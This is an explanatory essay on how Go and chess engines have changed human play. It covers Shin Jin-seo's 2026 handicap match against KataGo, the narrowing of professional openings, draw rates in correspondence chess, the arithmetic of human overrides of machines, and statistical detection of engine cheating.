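The match in Seoul in July 2026 tested a human player by results instead of an index. Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap as Black, and White received only half a point of komi. KataGo estimated that Shin started with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网. That percentage assumes engine-like play, and few people in the Go world expected him to win the match.

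| Game | Date | Result | Points given back from the 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | No final score |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). Early on, KataGo had approached one of his corners from an unusual distance. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would try to trick him instead of playing its best moves. He defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost.

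In the second game Shin opened with the "flying knife", a long and complicated joseki that fills a large area, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo's search treated the sequence as very hard for an opponent to play correctly, because the program doesn't account for opponents who have memorised it. Shin had memorised it using KataGo's own answers. This helped him protect a lead against the engine, whether or not memorising improves a player's understanding.

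Shin was much less comfortable in the middle of that game. KataGo attacked, and he told 羊城晚报 that for a while he thought he would lose. He survived the fight, played the endgame accurately and won after about 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he had two handicap stones.

Shin avoided large fights in the third game. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, and he turned it into territory. He won after 221 moves (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Afterwards he said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI (이데일리, 2026, *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*).

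Shin gave back only seven points over the whole game, which is remarkable. Morse points out that this is about the value of komi, which would suggest that Shin could hold KataGo to a close game with no handicap except moving first without komi. But Morse doesn't believe he could. Shin deliberately gave up some points to keep the position simple, which he could do because he was ahead. In a nearly even game he would have had to accept complicated positions, where people usually lose to engines.

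### The terms of the match

KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo's handicap mode also seems to have been weaker than usual. KataGo learned this mode by playing against versions of itself that could examine fewer continuations. The mode makes it choose aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly, as a player starting 18.5 points behind needs to do. Morse believes KataGo might have won the fight in the second game with the mode at full strength. The evidence is mixed, though, because KataGo's strange early move in the first game was typical of the mode.

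Professionals usually win 10% of their games against FineArt with two stones. At that rate, Shin would have had less than a 3% chance of winning at least two out of three. The FineArt games are casual and allow a minute per move, so some combination of Shin's strength, his five hours of thinking time and the limits on KataGo probably explains his result. Three games are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

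Some headlines left out the handicap. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention it and describes a "3-hour match", although the second game alone took nearly five hours. The headline of 강 (2026), *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, gives the score in games, and the article mentions the two-stone handicap only in a photo caption. 观察者网 put the two stones in its headline and told readers that the players had not met on equal terms.

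The match can't show whether people have improved since 2016, because no professional from before then played KataGo on the same terms. A yearly match could eventually show improvement if the organisers kept the engine and its settings fixed, but they plan to make KataGo stronger whenever the human wins, so the results will be hard to compare.

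## Convergence on the engine's openings, and which players gained

Professional Go players' openings improved after 2017 but became much more alike. For about 15 years before then, each year's four most popular corner patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that this share then jumped to as much as 37%. Younger players gained more from engines than older ones, and the strongest players adopted the new patterns most fully. Engines may also have helped women catch up with men, but there is much less evidence for that.

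### From 200 patterns to 20

The same four researchers had written the 2021 study of move quality. This time they collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and looked at the first eight moves in a corner, with the players taking turns. To measure concentration across all the patterns, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

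H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the chance that two corners picked at random show the same pattern. It rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, or from about one in 200 to one in 20. If players used n patterns equally often, H would be n × (1/n)², or 1/n, so professionals went from the equivalent of about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

A single pattern accounts for much of the rise. Professionals had almost never played it before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. If that share and the new index describe the same year, the pattern contributes about 70% of the index (0.187 squared, or 0.035). The rest of play was about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 44 patterns. That is still far fewer than 200, so play also narrowed considerably among the other patterns.

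The count may slightly overstate the convergence. Choi and colleagues excluded corners where one player moved twice in a row, which happens when the opponent has played elsewhere. If professionals are now more willing to leave standard patterns unfinished, as Morse says, the data would miss some of that variety.

Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. In 2021, he told a Chinese news outlet that seeing the same openings again and again was "very tiring and painful to watch", Michelle Kim reports.

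Players also spent less time than before on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, which makes sense if they had studied the patterns at home. Because players now have more time to think in the middle game, it is more surprising that researchers have found so little improvement there.

### How openings became both newer and more alike

Shin and colleagues compared each game with all earlier games and found that professionals now leave previously recorded sequences earlier. Choi and colleagues compared games from the same year with each other and found that openings have converged. Both findings can be true. If every player drops the old patterns and takes up the same few new ones, current games will differ from past games but resemble each other.

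This can't be the whole explanation, because a pattern stops being new once somebody has played it. The rest comes from familiar corner patterns combining into new boards, as Vazquez Nuñez argued in objecting to the novelty tests. If the four corners are independent and each has 200 equally popular patterns, there are 1.6 billion possible combinations. With 20 patterns per corner, there are 160,000. Professional play could therefore lose 99.99% of its possible combinations and still produce a new board in most games.

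Real players don't choose their corners independently, so the true numbers are smaller. But the calculation shows why a measure based on whole boards would barely reflect the loss of variety Ke Jie complained about.

### Whether engines caused it

Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of players without engines, so their argument depends on timing. Concentration was low and stable from 2003 until the first strong public engine came out in February 2017, then rose sharply.

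*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) summarises research on four centuries of recorded play that found superhuman engines caused only a modest, brief disruption. The diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. On this view, some of the convergence comes from how information spreads among players, whatever its source.

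Better communication probably explains why everyone switched so quickly, but it explains the timing much less well. A gradual trend that left the share of the top corner patterns flat for 14 years is unlikely to have tripled that share soon afterwards.

Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Players didn't go back to their old patterns after those few years of upheaval. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns still made up more than half of play, even among the weakest professionals.

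Engines rate many opening moves as almost equal, so the reason players gave up so much variety is less obvious. Choi and colleagues suggest that players put the engine's win rate ahead of their own preferences. Another likely reason is that a popular pattern is easier to learn. Players already know how opponents will answer it, whereas someone with a private favourite has to work out every reply alone and may rarely get to use that preparation.

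### How often professionals play the engine's move

Shin Jin-seo follows engines so closely that fans call him "Shintelligence". A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that his moves matched the engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study. Michelle Kim reports these figures and also cites a 2023 study in which top players matched the engine on more than a third of their moves. In data from the researcher Shin and colleagues, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's first choice.

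These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different moves. Shin and colleagues used only the first 60 moves of each game, where matches with the engine are more common today. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) found that the match rate rose sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves, but much more slowly in later moves.

The rate at which a player matches the engine depends on which moves a study counts. If a player matches it on half of the first 50 moves and on 30% of the next 190, a study of the opening would report a rate of 50%, and a study of the whole game would report 34%. The rate also depends on which engine is used and how much time it gets for each move, because its first choice can change as it searches further. Researchers who accept any of the engine's top three moves will get a higher rate than those who accept only the first.

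A player can match the engine's move without having copied it. A strong player and an engine will both find obvious moves, such as saving a large group that the opponent is about to capture. Most of the games in Shin and colleagues' data are from before 2016, when nobody had an engine worth copying. Stronger players would match more often even if they never trained with an engine, so Shin Jin-seo's nine-point lead over the average reflects some mixture of imitation and skill.

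The match rate can also understate an engine's influence, because it counts only the engine's first choices and misses other engine moves that players have memorised. The change in one group's rate over time, measured with the same engine and settings, is therefore much more informative than any single figure.

### Younger players improved more

In their 2021 study, Choi and colleagues divided professionals by age at the time the first strong public engine came out. Over the first 30 moves, players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 percentage points per move more than older players. With three age groups, the pattern was a steady slope:

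| Age in February 2017 | Extra improvement per move, compared with players aged 30 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.302 percentage points |
| 20 to 29 | 0.198 percentage points |

Teenagers tend to improve at Go even without engines, but this probably explains little of the slope, because the younger players had not been gaining on the older ones in the two years before the release.

Younger players' extra improvement raised their chances of winning from roughly 51% to 54%. Because one player's win in Go is another's loss, older professionals won less often, even though many of them were playing better openings than ever.

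Choi and colleagues suggest that young people are more willing to try new technology and better at using it. Young players also had less to unlearn. Older professionals may also have had weaker incentives, if they earned more of their living from teaching and had fewer tournaments ahead of them.

Young players were gaining an advantage in Go long before engines added to it. According to *PAGE*, the average age of players in recorded professional games was between 30 and 50 before 1990, then fell below 30.

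### Stronger players converged more

The best players adopted the engines' patterns more fully than the weakest professionals did. In 2021, ten patterns popular that year made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten had made up only 4.02% and 2.48%, because players then favoured other patterns.

Choi and colleagues think the top players benefited more because an engine's moves come without explanations, and a player has to be very good to work out why a pattern is better and how to continue after it. The best players also had no stronger human to learn from, so they could learn things from an engine that they could not learn elsewhere.

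The researchers measured how often each group used certain patterns, so the convergence they found doesn't show how much each group's moves improved. Top players may have copied the engine more because they study more, or because their opponents are more likely to punish an outdated opening. They may also be younger on average, in which case age would explain some of the difference between strong and weak players.

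The gap in playing strength could have shrunk even while the gap in how closely players imitate the engine grew. Michelle Kim writes that engines have brought players closer together by helping everyone perfect their opening moves. If a weak professional used to lose three points in the opening and a strong one lost one, both can now lose almost none by memorising the moves.

### Have engines helped women catch up?

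The argument that engines helped women is about access to training. Nam Chi-hyung, the Go professor, told Michelle Kim that women found it hard to get into the male circles where the most competitive games took place. With an engine, women can train without access to those circles. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) similarly describes chess computers as a substitute for human training partners where those are scarce.

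Some women have had striking results since engines arrived. In November 2022 Choi Jeong, then the top-ranked woman, reached the final of the Samsung Cup and lost to Shin Jin-seo. Ryu (2022) reports in *Choi Jeong, New History in Women's Baduk... 'World's First' Major Runner-up* that she was the first woman to finish second in a major international tournament open to both sexes. In 2024 Kim Chae-young made headlines by winning in the playoffs of the Korean Go League, where she was the only woman.

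These successes fit the argument but don't prove it. A player has to win only a few games to reach the final of a knockout tournament, so one strong player can do it without any change in the general standard of women's play. Choi Jeong was already a professional before AlphaGo, so she learned most of her Go without engines. Women had also beaten the best men before. In 2000 Rui Naiwei, a Chinese professional playing in South Korea, won the Guksu, one of the country's most important open titles.

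Kim Eunji is a better example of a player who grew up with engines, since she was about ten when the first strong one came out. At 15, she won 40 games in the first half of 2022 (Trinks, 2022). That tied her for third in wins in South Korea with Park Jeonghwan, one of the country's leading men. Shin Jin-seo came first with 49. But she was young as well as female, and young players of both sexes gained from engines.

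The number of games a player wins is also a poor measure of strength, because women can enter women's tournaments as well as open ones. In Japan, three women won more games in 2022 than Ichiriki Ryo, one of the strongest men, but they also played more.

A proper test would track the yearly rating gap between, say, the top 50 women and the top 50 men, starting well before 2017. If engines opened up elite training, the gap should have begun to close faster after that date. Men outside the elite circles should have gained too, since they had the same difficulty finding strong opponents. Researchers would also have to account for other changes, such as the women's league that South Korea started in 2015, which gave women more serious games. Choi and colleagues recorded players' sex in their 2021 data but published comparisons only between age groups and between countries.

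The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes mostly from individual careers. Engines may also have helped women's confidence, as Kim Chae-young says they helped hers.

### Second-best openings in chess

Chess players have a stronger reason than Go players to avoid the engine's favourite openings. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so when both players know the best line, they can easily draw without thinking much. In Go, the points White receives for moving second (komi) normally include a half point to prevent ties, so one player still has to win after both have used the standard patterns.

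Players who need a win have reason to surprise opponents with an opening that the engine rates a fraction of a pawn below its top-rated one. Carlsen has often chosen openings that give him no clear advantage but lead to a long game.

That fraction of a pawn may matter very little between people. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports on games between versions of Stockfish limited to ratings between 1320 and 2500. White's choice among ten opening moves detectably affected the results. The effect of Black's choice among ten replies fell a little short of statistical significance (p = 0.091), though a larger sample might well detect one. Even so, an opening's disadvantage is evidently small compared with the effect of the mistakes that players of this strength make later.

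A second-best opening works only while it surprises opponents. Once it becomes popular, opponents prepare for it with engines, and players have to look for another. This keeps more openings in use than if everyone played only the best ones, but it doesn't reduce preparation and may increase it, since each player has to be ready for more possibilities.

### Shuffling the pieces

A more drastic response is to change the starting position so that nobody can prepare for it. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, presented such a game in 1996. Organisers draw the arrangement of the pieces behind the pawns at random, but the bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks. These rules allow 960 starting positions, which is why the game is usually called Chess960.

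A player who wanted to prepare all 960 starting positions as thoroughly as one ordinary opening would have to learn 233,280 lines, assuming 243 lines for each, as in the earlier example of a preparation file. Players see the position shortly before the game, so they have to rely on general principles from the first move.

Chess960 has drawbacks for players and spectators. Amateurs can't recognise the openings they have studied, and some starting positions favour White more than others. Players can still train with an engine, but they have to learn something that carries over to positions they haven't seen, not just memorise the engine's moves.

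By 2026 the game was established at the top level, but it remained secondary to ordinary chess. FIDE recognised its first official world championship in 2019. In 2025 Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner ran a tour of elite tournaments under the name Freestyle Chess. They quarrelled with FIDE over who could award a world title, then agreed with it to hold a joint world championship in February 2026. The match between Gukesh and Sindarov that November, for the title that still carries the most prestige, used the ordinary starting position.

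## When a person adds something to the machine's decision

Most chess tournaments ban engines during the game, but a few kinds of chess let players consult one before every move. These are a good test of whether a person can improve on a stronger machine, because anyone who could would win more games. For some years, people did improve on the engines' choices and won more games as a result. Players in top correspondence chess still choose every move themselves, but nearly all their games now end in draws.

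### Kasparov's experiment in León

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a format he called advanced chess, in which each player could use a chess engine during the game. People later nicknamed the human-and-engine teams "centaurs". In June 1998 he played an advanced chess match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could consult a large database of past games. The match ended 3–3.

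A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, as he recalled in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove that, but it makes sense, because an engine that catches oversights gives more help to the player who would have made more of them. The players still had to supply the plans, since engines of the time were much better at short-term tactics than at long-term strategy.

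### Two amateurs win the 2005 freestyle tournament

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Some teams included grandmasters, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with ordinary computers.

Kasparov credited the amateurs' win to their skill at directing the engines. An engine with limited time spends most of it on the moves that look best at first. A person can make it examine a move it has set aside, or run two engines and concentrate on positions where their evaluations differ. The amateurs were not the best chess players and did not have the fastest machine, so this kind of skill probably explains their win, though luck also matters in a single tournament.

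Other results from those years suggest that managing engines was a separate skill from playing chess. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two later tournaments in the series. Arno Nickel, a Berlin publisher whose rating in ordinary chess never passed 2128, won two correspondence games and drew a third in 2005 against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer. He presumably used engines too, and he had months to question their recommendations. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) found that engines made players' traditional chess abilities obsolete as a source of advantage, while new and lasting differences appeared in how well people worked with engines.

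That advantage seems to have lasted about a decade. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine finished first and the best centaur finished third. Kasparov said the same year that a centaur with a good operator could still outperform the top machines. Häggström dates the end of centaur chess to the late 2010s.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess provides much more evidence because people have played it continuously. Players have days or weeks for each move, so they have time to check a useful idea. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use databases and engines, with restrictions in certain events, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025).

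In the first world championship final, which began in 1950, 26% of games ended in draws, according to figures from the American correspondence league CCLA. The share was still only 36% in the 15th final, which began in 1996. It then rose as engines on ordinary computers caught up with the best human players:

| Final | Years | Games that ended in draws | Games the champion won |
|---|---|---|---|
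| 18th | 2003–2005 | 68% | 8 of 14 |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% | 6 of 16 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 90% | 3 of 16 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% | 2 of 16 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 100% of games played to a finish | None |

The champions' wins in the first three rows come from ICCF's results tables, *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, according to a forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. His losses make the final look slightly more competitive than the 29th, but the other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other, or 97%.

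### Ten world champions

The 33rd final had 17 players and 136 scheduled games. Tani (2025) gives the federation's official account in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event with ten games unfinished, and his opponents received wins in those games. The other 126 games were all draws. The ten players who received wins each scored 8.5 points out of 16 and shared the title.

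The other six players had already drawn with Dronov. They also lost no games, but they finished on 8 points and missed the title. Nothing anyone did on the board separated them from the champions. Two of the champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, had drawn their game with each other in 15 moves.

The next final has gone the same way so far. Tani (2026), in another *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes that 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!"

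Lower-level events have the same problem. In August 2025 ICCF announced that 13 players had shared first place in a tournament for title norms. Such tournaments average about 14 players, so that was probably nearly everyone. *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress* (Lockwood, 2025) lists a repair to the federation's website, which had been cutting off results announcements when a tournament had too many winners.

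People may still be having good ideas despite the draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, nobody can beat an opponent who makes no serious mistake, so a player might choose better moves all game and still get only half a point. But a person who could reliably add something to the machine's decision used to win games by doing so, and that is no longer possible.

### What one champion used to add

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final on tie-breaks, describes some of his earlier wins in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one, playing White, he reached a position from a published opening book. The book recommended castling. Engines of the time did too, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was useless, since Black could block White's progress on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won on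 move 77. The engines had counted the pawn correctly but hadn't searched far enough ahead to find the blockade.

In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. A quick engine search would show the move losing a piece, but a longer search showed that it worked. He had found the idea himself and used an engine to confirm it, much as Kasparov thought the amateurs had done in 2005.

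Edwards tried something similar in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force one of Black's pawns down the board, then attack on the other side. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn to b5. He believed he could force it one square further, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, and they drew after 119 moves.

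Edwards won only two games in that final, one of them because of a clerical error. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards*, that with Black he had looked for "the quickest and cleanest path to a draw", and he drew all eight of those games.

Wins were already rare before the neural-network engines of the early 2020s, which Edwards blames for making it suddenly difficult to win. Those engines probably made the problem worse. In the 27th final, which ended in 2014, 88% of games were drawn, and Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, put the share in top tournaments at 80% to 90%. Edwards's win over Lobanov was therefore already an exception when he played it.

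### Choosing and managing engines today

A correspondence player can still decide which engine to use, how long to run it and which positions to explore. These choices no longer seem to earn points against competent opponents. Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, claims that Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions, had a computer with 256 processor threads, many times more than a home machine. If so, he still finished with the same score as the other nine.

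Poor management can still lose points. In ICCF's *10th Webchess Open Tournament prel 10*, a group only partly finished in August 2025, four players rated from 2074 to 2428 had all drawn with each other. By the Elo formula, the lowest-rated of them should have scored about 12% against the highest. The group's only wins were against players rated 1612 and 1800. The results table doesn't show why those players lost, but they may have used engines badly or not at all, or run out of time.

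One contributor to Uski's thread thought the only win in the 33rd final might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. The strongest players have learned to avoid such mistakes, so they have little to gain by being more careful than their rivals.

This also makes them hard to rank. A draw between two players with equal ratings changes neither rating, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* explains that draws gave ICCF's old rating system little information for telling elite players apart. The federation has since adopted a new rating system.

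People still take part, though Lockwood puts the number worldwide at no more than a few thousand. Entries for the preliminaries of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. The final was harder to fill, and in 2024 the federation could fill only 15 of the 17 places with qualified players willing to compete. Presumably many players enjoy the analysis even if it rarely changes the result.

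### When an override helps

The same arithmetic applies wherever a person can override a machine. Suppose the decision is yes or no, so that when the person and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. An override then either fixes an error or spoils a sound decision:

errors afterwards = errors before − errors fixed + sound decisions spoiled

Overriding the machine reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A person who catches most of the machine's errors can still fail to reduce the total if they also override at least as many of its correct decisions.

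In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer overrides 37 of the 1,000, fixing 12 errors and spoiling 25 sound decisions. The reviewer has caught 60% of the errors and left more than 97% of the sound decisions alone, yet errors have risen from 20 to 33 because there were 980 sound decisions to spoil and only 20 errors to fix.

The same reviewer could have been useful with a worse machine. The table keeps both of the reviewer's rates the same and changes only the machine:

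| Machine's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 23 | 63 |
| 20 | 12 | 25 | 33 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 27 |

A person whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm as the machine improves. In practice this may happen sooner, because the errors a better machine still makes are probably harder for people to spot. The reviewer can avoid the harm by overriding the machine less often, but has to know which disagreements to drop.

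A count of errors also gives every error the same weight. If fixing an error prevents harm G and spoiling a sound decision causes harm L, overriding is worthwhile when the share of correct overrides is greater than L / (G + L). In the example, 32% of the overrides were right. If each error the reviewer fixed would have done three times as much harm as each one the reviewer introduced, the threshold would be 25%, and the overrides would have been worthwhile.

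Chess differs from this example because a position often has several good moves. A correspondence player who rejects the engine's first choice for another move that also holds the draw does not change the result. Players could therefore override their engines many times a game without affecting the outcome, and might reasonably feel they were contributing.

### Experiments with people and AI

Experiments outside chess fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating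 content such as text.

The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, so the average is weak evidence about today's systems. The comparison by relative strength is more useful. If it still holds, a person's involvement will make decisions worse in more tasks as AI improves.

A newer trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), tested a method for combining doctors' and AI's opinions on diagnostic cases, with 70 clinicians taking part. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% when they used traditional reference sources. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial gives no sign that the doctors improved the AI's answers, but it doesn't show that they made them worse either, because the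 gap between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant.

Written cases may understate what doctors can add, because the AI and the doctor get the same information. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that a patient is confused about which pills they took, which may not be in the record. An expert who knows something the machine doesn't has a good reason to override it, even if the machine is better at reasoning from the facts it has. Chess players rarely have this advantage because the whole position is on the board. They may know that an opponent handles a certain opening badly, which is why Edwards chose his opening against Osipov. But an opponent with an engine can make up for that weakness during the game.

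### Choosing what the machine should aim for

A person who can no longer improve the machine's moves may still choose the goal. Edwards did this when he aimed for quick draws with Black, which suited his position in the tournament. Similarly, a player who needs only a draw to win a title can sensibly reject the engine's top-ranked move for a safer one. This differs from an override in the earlier sense because the player has changed what counts as an error.

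People can easily mistake a method for a goal. Edwards's plan to drive Osipov's pawn down the board was a method for winning, and a strong enough engine could judge whether it would work. But his decision to settle for a draw depended partly on what he wanted. Similarly, an AI might predict the effects of two medical treatments better than any doctor, but the patient would still have to choose between a longer life and fewer side effects. The patient could keep that choice even if doctors no longer decided how to carry out the treatment.

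Correspondence players are now arguing about the goal of the game. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a 13-player tournament that began that November to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points. A draw normally earns each player two, but a player who finishes with more material can get three, leaving the opponent with one. A reader objected that players would become more cautious, since anyone who sacrificed a piece would risk getting only one point for a draw.

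Others want to change the starting position or the rules. Kaan lists several proposals in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, including removing one of White's pawns and making players use bad openings. Larry Kaufman, who develops the engine Komodo, favours penalising repeated positions and stalemate. He warns in the same thread that even if there were ten times as many decisive games, they might still be a tiny percentage of correspondence games.

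ICCF has tried unbalanced openings too. Harvey Williamson, who was playing in the test event, wrote in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that he expected 99% of the games to be decisive. But if the side with the better opening nearly always wins, the result depends on who got which side. Programmers can also adapt engines to new scoring systems or rules, so a change that brings back decisive games may not give players more influence over who wins.

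## Cheating and the proof that a person did the work

Correspondence chess players may use engines, so nobody needs to find out who thought of a move. Organisers who ban engines need a way to catch players who use them anyway. Spectators lose interest in a brilliant win once they learn that the winner secretly used an engine, whereas a correct artillery firing table was useful no matter who had calculated it.

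The Los Angeles Times article *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) reports that an engine's advice on a move or two at a critical moment would be enough for some high-level chess players to win.

### Keeping engines out

At in-person tournaments, officials mostly try to keep devices out of the playing hall. According to The Bridge, an Indian sports site, officials at the 2025 chess World Cup had a detector that finds the semiconductors in a device even when the device is off. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) make it an offence to bring in a phone or smart glasses, or to refuse a search, even if nobody proves that the player cheated. Some organisers also broadcast the moves several minutes late, so a helper at home with an engine often sees the position only after the player has moved.

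Officials can't search a player's room during an online game. They can require a camera, a microphone and a shared screen, but a cheat can still keep a second device out of view. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who analyses suspicious games for FIDE, told the Guardian that when the pandemic moved tournaments online, he had as much work in a day as he had previously had in a year (repeated in *Cheating at chess not again*, 2022).

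FIDE (2021) advised organisers of supervised online events to withhold prizes until they had finished checking the games. Some events can also disqualify a player without proof of cheating, though the penalty doesn't extend to in-person chess unless more evidence is found. This lower standard of proof is easier to defend when the penalty covers only online play, but a disqualification can damage a professional's reputation beyond online chess.

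The English chess organiser Malcolm Pein thinks the controls are disproportionate. In ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, he complains that fair-play officials have gained sweeping powers over arbiters although FIDE events have had hardly any cheating. But the low number of cases could mean that the controls work, or that officials miss the careful cheats.

### From matching moves to a deviation score

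When a search finds nothing, officials can compare the player's moves with an engine's. In an early attempt at this, during the 2006 world championship match between Kramnik and Topalov, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published figures showing how often Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* notes that nobody knew at the time how long Fritz had spent on each move or how often an elite grandmaster would normally match it. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan checked the figures and found that many of the moves did match. But many of those were forced, and once he removed them, Kramnik's match rate was normal.

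Regan's statistical method is now the only one that FIDE approves. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, Regan (2025) explains it to arbiters by comparing chess moves to coin tosses. The first step is to find how often an honest player of a given strength chooses the move the engine ranks first, which is about 50 times in 100 for someone rated about 2100. The rate rises from 39% for a player rated 1400 to only 61% for one rated 2800.

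The next step is to count the player's actual matches and measure how far they are from the expected number. Honest players vary, so the difference means little until one divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance. If each of n moves has a probability p of matching, then:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

z = (actual matches − n × p) / standard deviation

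Suppose a 2100-rated player makes 200 moves and matches the engine on 125. The expected number is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The 25 extra matches give a z-score of 25 / 7.1, or about 3.5. An honest player would score that high about once in 5,000 times.

The calculation assumes that the player faced a typical mixture of positions. Regan suggests supposing that 20% of positions have an obvious best move. Our player would then match on all 40 obvious moves and on 60 of the other 160, for a total of 100. But if 80 of the 200 positions were obvious, the same player would match on those 80 and on 45 of the other 120. The expected total would then be 125, the same as the suspicious result.

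Regan therefore uses two tests. The quick one can screen a whole tournament within an hour of the games finishing, but it relies on broad averages. The full test takes hours per game. It estimates how likely a player with that rating is to choose each legal move in each position, then corrects for successive moves not being independent. It also combines the match rate with two other measures, including how much value the player's moves lose on average. The full test very often shows that the positions were unusually forcing, which lowers the score.

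Regan's own screening shows why the quick test can't justify a ban. In 2023 it produced a score equivalent to a z of 5 for a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9. If honest players' scores followed a perfect bell curve, one that high would occur about once in 3.5 million performances, and Regan estimates that FIDE events with prizes produce close to 100,000 performances a year. The player may have cheated with very little success, but more likely the quick test gives extreme scores more often than the bell curve implies.

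### What a score of 3.5 proves

Among 10,000 honest players, about two would score 3.5 or higher by chance. Whether a high score should worry an official therefore depends on how many players cheat. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person and one in 50 online. The table applies those rates to 10,000 players and assumes, generously, that every cheat scores at least 3.5.

| Setting | Cheats | Honest players who reach 3.5 | Share of high scorers who cheated |
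|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Online | 200 | 2 | 99% |

The same score is strong evidence of cheating online but leaves an in-person player more likely innocent than guilty, so when FIDE has no other evidence, it requires a score of 5.00 in person and 4.25 online. One honest player in almost 100,000 would reach 4.25. If officials have other evidence, such as a hidden phone, they can use a score as low as 2.50 to support it.

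A player who scores above the threshold has to rebut a presumption of cheating. This is hard for the rare honest player who played far better than usual, because there may be no evidence that they didn't cheat. A careful cheat, meanwhile, may never come near the threshold. In the example of 200 moves, someone who took one engine move in each of seven games would add at most seven matches, which raises z by about 1.

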